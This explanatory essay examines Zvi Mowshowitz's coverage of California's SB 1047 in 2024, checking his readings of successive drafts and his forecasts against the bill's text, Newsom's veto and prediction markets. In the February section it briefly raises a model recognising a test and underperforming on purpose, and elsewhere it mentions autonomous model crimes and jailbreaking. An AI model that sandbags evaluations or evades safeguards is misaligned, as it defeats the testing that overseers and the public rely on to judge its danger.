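# Zvi Mowshowitz's Coverage of California's SB 1047 and His Forecasts of Its Fate, 2024

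## The bill, the commentator and the governor's decision

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required the companies that train them to plan for, test for and guard against catastrophes, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the companies concerned have their headquarters in California, so people far outside the state cared about the outcome.

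The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz followed the bill from start to finish. He explained its text, argued for its passage, and predicted along the way what would happen to it. Wanting the bill to pass could have led him to read it too kindly or overestimate its chances. His posts are dated, so readers can check whether it did.

### A writer who reads bills

On the information page of his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz calls it primarily a blog about AI. He usually publishes five posts a week, including a long round-up of AI news. He considers himself a journalist, and he warns readers that he works too quickly to check every fact, so some errors will get through. He came to this work from betting and trading, which he discusses for much of his interview on *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. He also says in the interview that the weekly format began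 with Covid, and that he tried a weekly AI post after someone suggested the switch. Readers liked it, and it took over his working day. The series reached number 165 in April 2026.

Mowshowitz reads legislation in full and then writes about it at length. He calls this "RTFB", for "read the bill" with an expletive added. He did it when Wiener first proposed SB 1047, and in his May 2024 post *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* he told readers he had read the text again. A shorter version, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, ran that month in the magazine *Asterisk*. In it he wrote, "Nothing is a substitute for reading the actual bill." On 20 August, after the last big round of amendments, he read the whole bill again for a guide that quotes long passages with his commentary underneath.

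Mowshowitz openly supported the bill. The *Asterisk* article lists flaws in the draft and proposes fixes, but is favourable overall. By August, in *Guide to SB 1047*, he was calling the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, pointed his own readers to Mowshowitz's posts and described them as "strongly in support". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, said he had started out sceptical, then passed on Mowshowitz's finding that the bill was pretty good and that people had been misrepresenting it. If Mowshowitz had misread the bill, his mistake would have reached their readers too.

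### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly imposed duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, publishing it with redactions. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more from certain cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight, or something comparably grave. It could not release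 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The standard throughout was reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence in American common law. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused actual harm or imminently threatened public safety, the Attorney General could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's training-compute cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and employees who reported dangers were protected from retaliation.

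Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill, as the center disclosed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #42*. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, publicly opposed the bill even though it came from a state senator in their own party.

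### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the legislature's action history, as copied on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments | 9–1 |
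| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly writes further amendments into the text | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Legislature sends it to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |
| 30 September | Deadline for the governor to act | |

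Some sources give other tallies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41–9. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives it as 49–15, and his *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the last Senate vote as 29–9. California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call if the result stays the same, which probably explains the differences. The most reliable figures are 48–16 and 30–9, because the action history cites the official journal page for each floor vote and the list of Assembly ayes contains 48 names.

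Opposition to the bill grew as it moved through the legislature. No senator voted against it in committee, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The first "no" vote in an Assembly committee came in July, followed by three in August. Nine senators opposed the bill when it returned to the Senate, even though the August amendments had softened it in several places to meet objections from Anthropic and others. It still passed comfortably, but the May vote was by then an outdated guide to what the governor would decide.

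### Sign, veto or wait

Under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution (the text is in Justia's *California Constitution*), a California governor can sign a bill, veto it by returning it with his objections to the house where it began, or let it become law by doing nothing. He has until 30 September to act on bills that pass before 1 September in the second year of a session and are still on his desk on or after that date. Tong (2024) reported this deadline for Reuters in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature*.

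SB 1047 would therefore have become law if Newsom had done nothing, but he vetoed it a day before the deadline. Governors seldom let a bill become law without signing it, as the news site CalMatters (2024) noted that September, so this option matters little in practice. It matters a little for forecasting, because "Newsom will sign the bill" and "the bill will become law" are different predictions. If he had let the deadline pass, the first would have been false and the second true.

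The legislature could in theory still have overridden Newsom's veto, which takes two-thirds of the members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes but the Assembly with only 48, six short of the threshold. Fifteen Assembly members had not voted, so the six votes could in principle have come from them. The bill had less support than most of those Newsom rejected. In October, CalMatters (2024) counted 189 vetoes for the year and found that 170 of those bills had passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote.

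None of those 170 became law over his objection either. The legislature last overrode a veto of a whole bill in 1979, though Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024) also lists an override of a single spending item in February 1980. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told a CalMatters reporter that legislators avoid overrides out of party loyalty and self-protection, because a governor they have overruled tends to veto more of their bills. Wiener, discussing another of his vetoed bills, told the same reporter that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen." Time was also limited, because the legislature has 60 days to consider a veto, not counting joint recesses, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly File Governor’s Vetoes* (2024) gives 30 November as the date the session ended for good. Mowshowitz had predicted in August, in *AI #78*, that the outcome would depend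 on Newsom alone.

### The reasons Newsom gave

The California State Senate's *Senate File Governor’s Vetoes* (2024) prints Newsom's veto message in full. His central objection was that the bill sorted models by their cost and how much computation went into them, and he asked whether the law should instead be based on the actual risks a system poses. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He added that the bill could also curtail useful innovation.

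Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether anyone deployed a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" so long as a large system performed them. This objection reflects an old divide in AI policy between model-based regulation, which binds the developer of a powerful model however people use it, and use-based regulation, which binds particular applications and those who deploy them. SB 1047 was model-based, while Newsom leans towards use-based regulation in much of his message.

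The governor still supported regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and those who thought the state should have no role in the national security side of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He cited work already under way, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, risk analyses by his own agencies, and more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. He closed by promising to work with the legislature. The same day, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts would help the state develop guardrails.

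### How to score a forecast

Besides Mowshowitz, other people were forecasting the bill's fate by betting in prediction markets, which trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a hypothetical state bill on bicycle helmets becomes law. If the contract sells for 70 cents, a trader who thinks the true chance is 80 per cent expects to make 10 cents on each one, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is lower than 70 per cent sell, which pushes it down. If the two sides balance at 70 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 70 per cent. The estimate is rough because some markets are so small that a few people set the price, fees distort it, and some sites don't use real money.

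Before looking at any market, a sensible forecaster would start with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind usually happen. Newsom vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached his desk in 2024. The forecaster would then adjust that figure for SB 1047, which was not a typical bill because Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the helmet bill an 80 per cent chance of becoming law, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the governor vetoes it. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent, which gives no information about the outcome, scores 0.25 every time.

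Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p scores (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average, and lower scores are better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the true chance is 80 per cent, a forecast of 80 averages 0.16, while exaggerating to 95 averages about 0.18 and hedging to 60 averages 0.20.

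These are averages, and SB 1047 was one bill. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and a single case cannot show that. If the governor vetoes the helmet bill, the forecaster who said 80 per cent gets a poor score of 0.64, but one in five of her 80 per cent forecasts should fail if she is well calibrated. Even 25 such forecasts would be a weak test, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 20 to come true, and anything from 16 to 24 would be unsurprising. A single outcome does carry a little information. If a rival had put the helmet bill's chances at 40 per cent, the veto was three times as likely on his view as on hers (60 per cent against 20). That should move an onlooker some way towards his view, but it is very weak evidence about which of them to trust on the next bill.

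Mowshowitz's forecasts are also difficult to score because he mostly made them in words. In that August post he wrote that if Newsom wanted the bill to become law, "it almost certainly will become law". This is a strong statement, but it is conditional, and on whether Newsom wanted the bill to become law, Mowshowitz said only that Newsom was not telling. The statement includes no numerical probability to score, and inventing one for him would amount to choosing his score.

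## What he said the bill would do, checked against its text

Mowshowitz's claims about the bill's contents are easier to check than his forecasts because the drafts are still available. Legislators rewrote the bill several times between February and August, so it is fair to judge each claim only against the draft he was reading at the time.

### February: a good start with loopholes

*On the Proposed California SB 1047* went through the bill section by section soon after Wiener introduced it. The first draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as one that was. Before training, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability, roughly the ability to help cause a catastrophe. Unless it could make that determination, which would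 exempt it from most of the bill's duties, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol.

Mowshowitz supported the bill and judged the draft a good-faith effort that would help on balance, but most of his complaints were that it was too weak. A developer could escape the duties by showing that its model would score below an existing safe model on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. He objected that the developer might hold its scores down on purpose, or that the older model's makers might have inflated theirs by training to the test. The new model might also turn out more capable than anyone predicted, or might recognise a test and underperform. He thought the penalties were ineffective too, and concluded, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can."

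Mowshowitz disliked two parts of the bill because he thought they did too much. One would have made sellers of computing power publish uniform prices, and the other would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which he called a terrible idea. Legislators dropped the pricing rule in August and kept CalCompute, subject to funding.

He also missed a serious flaw at first. The draft put almost no duties on "derivative" models, those built from somebody else's model, and he told their makers "you're fine, that's it". By May he was calling the bill's definition of these models one of its two big problems.

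### The argument with Dean Ball

Much of the February post is an attack on the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball had argued in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. He replied to the post the following week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024).

Ball and Mowshowitz clashed most directly over what a developer had to do before training. Ball had written that the bill applied the precautionary principle to all AI development. Mowshowitz answered that he saw no such rule before training, and that a developer unable to show its model was safe could train it first and certify it later. Ball replied by quoting the draft, which said that before training such a model the developer "shall do all of the following" and listed nine duties. Ball was right that the bill imposed duties before training,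 and Mowshowitz had summarised several of them himself earlier in the same post. Developers did not have to prove a model safe before training it, as Mowshowitz said, but he was wrong, at least by June, to add that no one was saying a developer could not train. The ninth duty in the California Legislature's draft of 5 June required a developer to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

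Ball also noticed that Mowshowitz had left out perjury. Developers certified their safety determinations under penalty of perjury, and Ball warned that a developer that was simply mistaken risked four years in jail. He then partly withdrew the point, since perjury usually requires a knowingly false statement. Mowshowitz replied in May that American prosecutors bring only 300 to 400 federal perjury cases a year, nearly always for blatant lies. The bill itself contained a better answer. Under the California Legislature's draft of 16 April, a developer that made a good-faith error about its exemption still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

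*Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024) still described the bill in April as requiring developers to "guarantee" safety under penalty of perjury, though the April draft required less than a guarantee. Ball also put the damage threshold for a model's autonomous crimes in the tens of millions of dollars, when the draft set it at $500 million.

Mowshowitz and Ball's disagreement over open-source models was mostly about the future. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill would not ban any existing open model. Ball admitted that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", but he expected open models to reach GPT-4's level before long and so fall under the performance test, a prediction that no draft of the bill could settle. In May, Mowshowitz conceded part of Ball's case. He accepted that if nobody found a way to make open models safe, holding their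 developers responsible might one day limit how capable such models could become.

Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how to read a law. Ball assumed that officials could enforce the bill as written. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic, because if officials enforced every law to the letter, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball replied that if enforcement depends on discretion, it matters who exercises it. This is a good reply, and it is awkward for Mowshowitz, because his standing advice is to read the bill and he could not easily also tell critics not to take its wording literally.

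### May: two flaws and their repair

The bill drew little attention until the spring, when a wave of strong objections spread across Twitter and Substack, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Asterisk*. He collected the objections and answered them on 2 May in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. He dismissed many as misreadings but agreed that two were serious.

The draft bill's definition of a derivative model set no limit on further training. Suppose a company called Acme took Llama-3 400B, a large model that Meta was then training, and trained it with another 10^27 operations, ten times the bill's threshold, to make a far more capable Acme-5. Acme-5 would still be a derivative of Meta's model, so Meta, not Acme, would be responsible for it. Mowshowitz credited critics of the bill with spotting this. He proposed that responsibility should pass to the new developer once it used more than 25 per cent of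 the original training compute, or 10^26 operations if that was lower.

He also objected to the test for hazardous capability. Under the draft, the test was whether a harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to any covered model. If such models became ordinary office tools, a terrorist group's use of one to run its payroll might meet that test. He wanted the model compared with other covered models already known to be safe, so that a developer would be responsible only for the extra danger its own model created.

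Quintin Pope, a critic of the bill, noted that cybercriminals had caused about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023. If 5 per cent of them used the best open model, attacks involving that model would cause $625 million of damage, above the bill's $500 million threshold, even if the model made no attack worse. Mowshowitz rejected this objection, replying that the draft counted $500 million of damage only when it came from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes autonomously. Those conditions would have no purpose if any $500 million of damage were enough. This is a sound way to read a statute, but the draft also had a catch-all for threats of "comparable severity", and Mowshowitz suggested extra wording to narrow it.

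The California Legislature's June draft fixed both flaws much as he had proposed. It included the 25 per cent rule, changed the comparison to exclude models that qualified as safe, and adjusted the $500 million figure for inflation, as he had also requested. He had diagnosed the bill well, but whether he influenced it is less clear, because Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had suggested a similar limit on derivative models.

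### What the amendments changed

The table compares three versions published by the California Legislature: the drafts of 16 April and 5 June, and the final bill.

| Provision | 16 April | 5 June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | As in June, plus large fine-tunes |
| When a fine-tuner becomes responsible | No line | Above 25% of original compute | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
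| Limited duty exemption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance, short of certainty | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board in an existing agency |
| Fines on developers | For violations | For violations | Only after harm or with imminent risk |

The $100 million floor replaced the performance test that had worried Ball. Under that test, the bill could have covered a small company in 2027 or 2028 just for matching the best models of 2024 at a fraction of the cost. The new rule was easier to apply, and Mowshowitz recalled in August that it was much better received.

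The positive safety determination was called a "limited duty exemption" in April. Critics often said that developers needed one to train a model, but Mowshowitz correctly answered that it was optional. Its removal after June also had a drawback, since a developer with an expensive but harmless model could no longer avoid the paperwork. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024), regretted the change because it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

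"Reasonable assurance" is an auditor's term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Mowshowitz was right in May that critics were wrong to read it as proof. He called "reasonable care", which lets a developer weigh costs against benefits, the more relaxed standard. He defended it as the best available because the alternatives were a government checklist or liability for any harm regardless of fault.

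He was less happy to lose the Frontier Model Division. Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen had warned that a new regulator would look for things to regulate, and Anthropic wanted the division removed, but Mowshowitz thought the state badly needed officials who understood these models. Under the final bill, most reports went to the Attorney General instead. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* described the replacement board's work as safety guidance and audits.

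Mowshowitz's summary of the fines was narrower than the bill. The short version of his August guide said the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm. The California Legislature's final text allowed a fine if the violation caused any death, injury or damage to property. He quoted an earlier form of that clause further down in the guide. A violation that led to one death could have brought a fine of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

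Mowshowitz called it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a disaster, and said that early enforcement had become much harder. That was true of fines but not of injunctions, which are court orders to act or stop. The June draft let a judge grant one only after harm or when risk was imminent. The final bill had no such condition, so on paper the Attorney General had more room than in June to stop a careless developer early. Mowshowitz listed a "simplification of injunctive relief" among the changes but still said injunctions had a high bar to clear.

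Many of the August changes followed a letter in which Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Mowshowitz counted six major requests from the company. Legislators had granted three, mostly granted two and refused one, so he disputed Anthropic's description of the result as "halfway". His count gives every request equal weight, though Anthropic may have cared most about the one legislators refused.

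### Did the shutdown rule ban open models?

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a bill requiring it to be able to do so would make it unlawful to release a covered model for download. Many opponents believed SB 1047 had this effect, but Mowshowitz denied it from February onwards.

The wording Mowshowitz relied on in the spring was less clear than he suggested. In the California Legislature's April draft, a full shutdown meant stopping the model on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took "a person" to mean the developer. He argued that drafters who meant every copy everywhere would not have mentioned custody or control. He was probably right about what they intended, but the draft defined "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so a hostile lawyer could have applied the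 clause to a copy on anybody's computer. The words about control would still have had some effect under that reading, because they excluded government machines and copies that had escaped everyone's control.

In June, legislators limited the shutdown rule to the original developer and the operators of computing clusters, and exempted models released under a licence open to anyone. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked the exemption to the worries of open-source supporters. The final version covered only training and copies "controlled by a developer". So by August Mowshowitz was right that the rule did not ban open models. He was also right that this left a safety gap, since nobody could withdraw a dangerous open model once it was released. But when he wrote that people who still said the rule banned open models were "either misinformed or lying", he did not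 mention that an earlier draft had given them some reason to think so.

Another part of the bill posed a more serious difficulty for open models. It required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk either, but users of an open model can cheaply strip out its safeguards. Mowshowitz accepted that this requirement might hold back some releases, and thought those releases should wait.

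His account of the rule also left out a gap. He told readers that the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tune costing less than $10 million, which was surely the intention. But the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and stayed within the limit on operations. Read literally, this meant that a $50,000 fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards, the case the two sides had been arguing about, was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. A court might have repaired this apparent slip. The Assembly amended the bill again two days after he published, so he may never have seen the final wording.

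### Could officials lower the $100 million threshold?

Regulators could not have lowered the bill's $100 million cost threshold without a new law. Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people felt confident of this, so the error was common. It probably came from a feature of the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Frontier Model Division would have set the threshold for computing operations from 2027, but a covered model would still have had to cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's final bill gave that power to the Government Operations Agency and kept the $100 million minimum, adjusted for inflation.

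Mowshowitz went a little further and wrote that lowering the threshold for operations would have no effect, but that depended on the price of computing. Suppose that in 2027, 10^26 operations cost $70 million. Any model costing over $100 million would then have used more than 10^26 operations, and a lower threshold would have covered no additional models. If they cost $130 million instead, a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations would have cost $104 million, and a lower threshold could have covered it. Mowshowitz was very confident that prices would fall far enough. That was reasonable, but it meant his claim depended on a forecast as well as on the bill's text.

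### Objections from his readers

A reader commenting on the August guide worried that the new board might start with catastrophes and end up issuing guidance on misinformation or deceptive images, which developers would feel pressed to follow. Mowshowitz said he was confident that the courts would apply the law as written, and that he would happily bet on it. The reader proposed a bet that the board's guidance would spread to such topics. Another commenter objected that non-binding guidance is a much weaker threat than a judge holding a company liable. Nobody took the bet.

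The bill's text mostly supports Mowshowitz here. The California Legislature tied the guidance to critical harms and asked developers only to "consider" it. But the agency could issue "more specific components of, or requirements under" a developer's duties, and a company that ignored such guidance would have had to explain why in court. The reader was worried about informal pressure, which a narrow definition only partly addresses.

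Another reader argued that the bill would make it illegal to release any capable model that users could "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safeguards. The reader thought that society might do better to accept some AI-assisted hacking and fix its software. In the guide, Mowshowitz had already told developers either to find defences that work or to test their models on the assumption that someone would jailbreak them. He thought that if a jailbroken model was dangerous, that was a reason for more caution. He assured developers that they would be held responsible only for harm that a hacker could not have done by other means.

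That assurance was broader than the bill's wording. The final bill exempted harm from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere, and ordinary people cannot write sophisticated computer viruses. The reader had noticed this and wanted the standard to be what a human expert could do. Mowshowitz could cite the words "materially enabled", which he took to require a contribution that made a real difference to the outcome, but the bill never defined them. The reader had also overstated the case, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks of very large harms.

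### Where he questioned motives

Mowshowitz had reason to be irritated. After the August amendments, for example, *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI* compared the bill to nuking Silicon Valley twice, down from three times. But he also accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and others of a "deeply dishonest campaign" to spread falsehoods knowingly. The bill's text can prove that a claim was false, but not that the person making it knew. His main evidence was the false claims themselves and polls showing about 65 per cent for the bill and 25 per cent against, neither of which shows what the companies believed. In the same passage he allowed that many objectors were genuinely confused and had never examined a law so closely, which would explain many of the same errors without dishonesty.

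He also inferred too much from his argument that the bill mostly restated existing law. Because developers already had to take reasonable care, he said, a company that saw the bill as a threat to its business must have been planning to be negligent. But his own guide lists new burdens that a careful company could have objected to, including annual audits, published safety plans and lawsuits by the Attorney General.

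## What he expected before the veto, and what the markets said

In the posts where he discussed the decision most directly, Mowshowitz offered conditions and a few leanings, but no probability that Newsom would sign SB 1047. He had opened a prediction market on the bill in February, when Wiener introduced it. The table shows the chance that the bill would become law, according to prediction markets on Polymarket, where people trade with real money, and Manifold, where they mostly use play money.

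| Date (2024) | Mowshowitz | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opens a Manifold market on the bill | |
| 22 August | Says the amended bill is likelier to pass, and that all turns on Newsom, who is "not telling" | |
| 27 August | Says bills "either will or won't" reach Newsom | |
| 17 September, before Newsom's remarks | | Polymarket 46% |
| 17 September, after them | | Polymarket 20% |
| 20 September | | Manifold 23% and 26% |
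| 26 September | Tells readers to keep calling the governor | |
| 29 September | | Newsom vetoes the bill; the Manifold market resolves "no" |

### What he committed himself to in August

In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz said that the bill's fate depended on Newsom, and he was right. Both houses approved it within a week, before Newsom had commented on it directly. Aaronson, writing after the Assembly vote, also thought the outcome was "basically up to" Newsom. Mowshowitz's forecast was fairly safe, given the bill's easy passage through the Senate in May, but it also implied that the legislature would not override a veto.

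Mowshowitz wrote that California's legislators never override vetoes, which was accurate enough for a 2024 forecast. This was less widely known than he might have assumed. One commenter in the forum thread *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (2024) had only just learned it and wondered why California differed from other places.

Mowshowitz's weakest claim was that a bill Newsom was known to oppose would probably not reach the governor's desk. SB 1047 doesn't refute this, because Newsom had not said he opposed it. But Newsom vetoed 189 bills that year, so legislators were either willing to send him bills he disliked or unable to tell which ones he disliked. Either way, a bill reaching his desk was weak evidence of his view of it.

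Anyone who believed Mowshowitz's claim should have become more hopeful when SB 1047 passed. For example, a reader might at first think Newsom is equally likely to favour or oppose the bill, and that legislators pass 95 per cent of the bills he favours but only 40 per cent of those he opposes. Once the bill passes, she should put the chance that he favours it at 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.20), or about 70 per cent. If legislators actually pass 90 per cent of the bills he opposes, the chance is only about 51 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and not Mowshowitz's, but they show how his claim could make a supporter too optimistic.

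He also considered the amended bill "more likely to pass", though less beneficial than the earlier version. It did pass, but nobody can know whether the stronger version would have. The amendments won over some people outside the legislature. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said they had dealt with his two main concerns, and the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who had thought the bill went too far, now called it "very reasonable". Mowshowitz noticed that politicians were harder to move. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, admitted that the bill was considerably better but still opposed it. Her reaction was a better guide to Newsom's decision than Buterin's or Hammond's.

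Mowshowitz was too dismissive of the opposition. He wrote in *AI #78* that "the central opposition lives on vibes" and that it was using false claims to look bigger than it was. He doubted that Nancy Pelosi was seriously involved, because her statement against the bill looked so clumsy. He said he had heard nothing from Andreessen Horowitz or Meta since the amendments, and that the opponents he considered dishonest had largely gone quiet.

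In *AI #83*, Mowshowitz told readers about a petition for a veto that Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly led. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had heard people discuss which of Newsom's friends the firm had hired to lobby him. Pelosi publicly thanked Newsom after the veto, and a trader on Mowshowitz's Manifold market remarked that she had "cared enough to have a tweet ready". None of this proves that Pelosi or the firm changed Newsom's mind. Still, Mowshowitz's support for the bill seems to have affected his judgment, because he took the weakness of his opponents' arguments as a sign of political weakness.

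### From the floor votes to the last weekly post

By 27 August he no longer leaned either way. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), his round-up of positions just before the floor votes, opens with "This is the endgame" and adds only that various bills would or would not reach Newsom, who would sign some of them, a forecast that no outcome could have proved wrong.

The round-up's idea that other AI bills could make a veto easier held up well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported AB 3211, a California bill that by then concerned labels and other information about the origin of AI-generated images, audio and video. Mowshowitz suggested three possible motives, one of which was that if Newsom felt pressure to sign something on AI, a different bill might take SB 1047's place. In *AI #83* he mentioned a similar theory, that Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes and digital replicas of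 performers partly to see whether Hollywood actors would forget about SB 1047. In his veto message, a month after the round-up, Newsom did point to the other AI bills he had signed, though that doesn't establish his motive.

In early September he relayed an argument that a veto might hurt Newsom politically, because the bill did well in polls. He added that he was never sure how much to conclude from polls on subjects few voters think about, a sensible doubt that kept him from treating the bill's popularity as a forecast.

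In *AI #83*, his last weekly post before the veto, Mowshowitz quoted Newsom telling the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Mowshowitz replied, "So, keep calling, then", and printed the governor's telephone number. He also hoped that the remark was not code for "still fielding bribe offers". He thought there was barely any pretence that Newsom would veto the bill on its merits, so he expected a political decision between the wishes of technology donors and public opinion, but he did not say which he expected to win.

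An advocate has a reason to avoid giving a number at that stage, because readers are less likely to phone a governor if they have just read that he will probably ignore them. Mowshowitz may simply have been unsure. But by late September the markets strongly favoured a veto, and readers who relied on *AI #83* for the bill's chances would not have learned this.

### What each market was asking

Mowshowitz's market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* (2024), would pay out on "yes" if the bill became law in substantially similar form. He reserved the right to say no if legislators had "gutted" it until it did almost nothing, so traders were betting partly on his opinion of the amendments. This mattered in August, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that legislators had significantly weakened the bill, but Mowshowitz had written that it was still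 "highly useful".

A second Manifold market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* (2024), gave separate odds for each of the governor's three options. On 20 September these were 77 per cent for a veto, 17 per cent for a signature and 6 per cent for the bill becoming law unsigned. Only 35 people had traded in this market. The same page listed Mowshowitz's market at 26 per cent, a separate market on a veto at 75 per cent, and a copy of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus at 23 per cent.

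These prices differed slightly. The three-way market implied a 23 per cent chance that the bill would become law, signed or unsigned, three points below Mowshowitz's market. The Metaculus question required Newsom's signature, so its 23 per cent should have matched the 17 per cent for signing. Gaps of three to six points are common where people play for small stakes, so little should be read into any single figure. Every market implied odds of about three to one or higher in favour of a veto.

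On Polymarket, 519 people traded about $554,000 on whether the bill would be law by the end of 30 September. If Newsom vetoed it earlier, the market was to stay open until then in case legislators overrode him. Mowshowitz's market resolved on 29 September, the day of the veto, although its terms referred to the end of the session, which was formally two months away. The early resolution made no practical difference because nobody expected an override.

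None of this shows whether Mowshowitz bet on the bill. In *AI #78* he disclosed a relevant trade, buying more Nvidia shares after hearing that Pelosi had bought some, but he mentioned no bet on SB 1047.

### Was an even chance of a veto too high?

Before Newsom spoke about the bill, some forecasters thought the markets were too pessimistic about it. The forum thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* (2024) compared the market's figure with a base rate of 15 per cent. One participant could see why the base rate might be too low for this bill, but had found no evidence for a higher figure except a Manifold question. The complaint was reasonable, because the market price isn't evidence of its own accuracy if traders have no information of their own and are mostly watching the price.

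Others in the thread gave reasons to expect a veto. Newsom was a far more visible target than any individual legislator, and he alone would take the blame if he let the bill through. One participant argued that he wanted to be president, so he cared more about the national party and big technology companies. State legislators had probably resented Pelosi's intervention in their business, so their votes were a poor guide to how he would respond to it. On the other side, a participant called his record on big technology companies "a bit murky" and recalled that he had once proposed a "data dividend" that would give people a share of the money companies made from their data.

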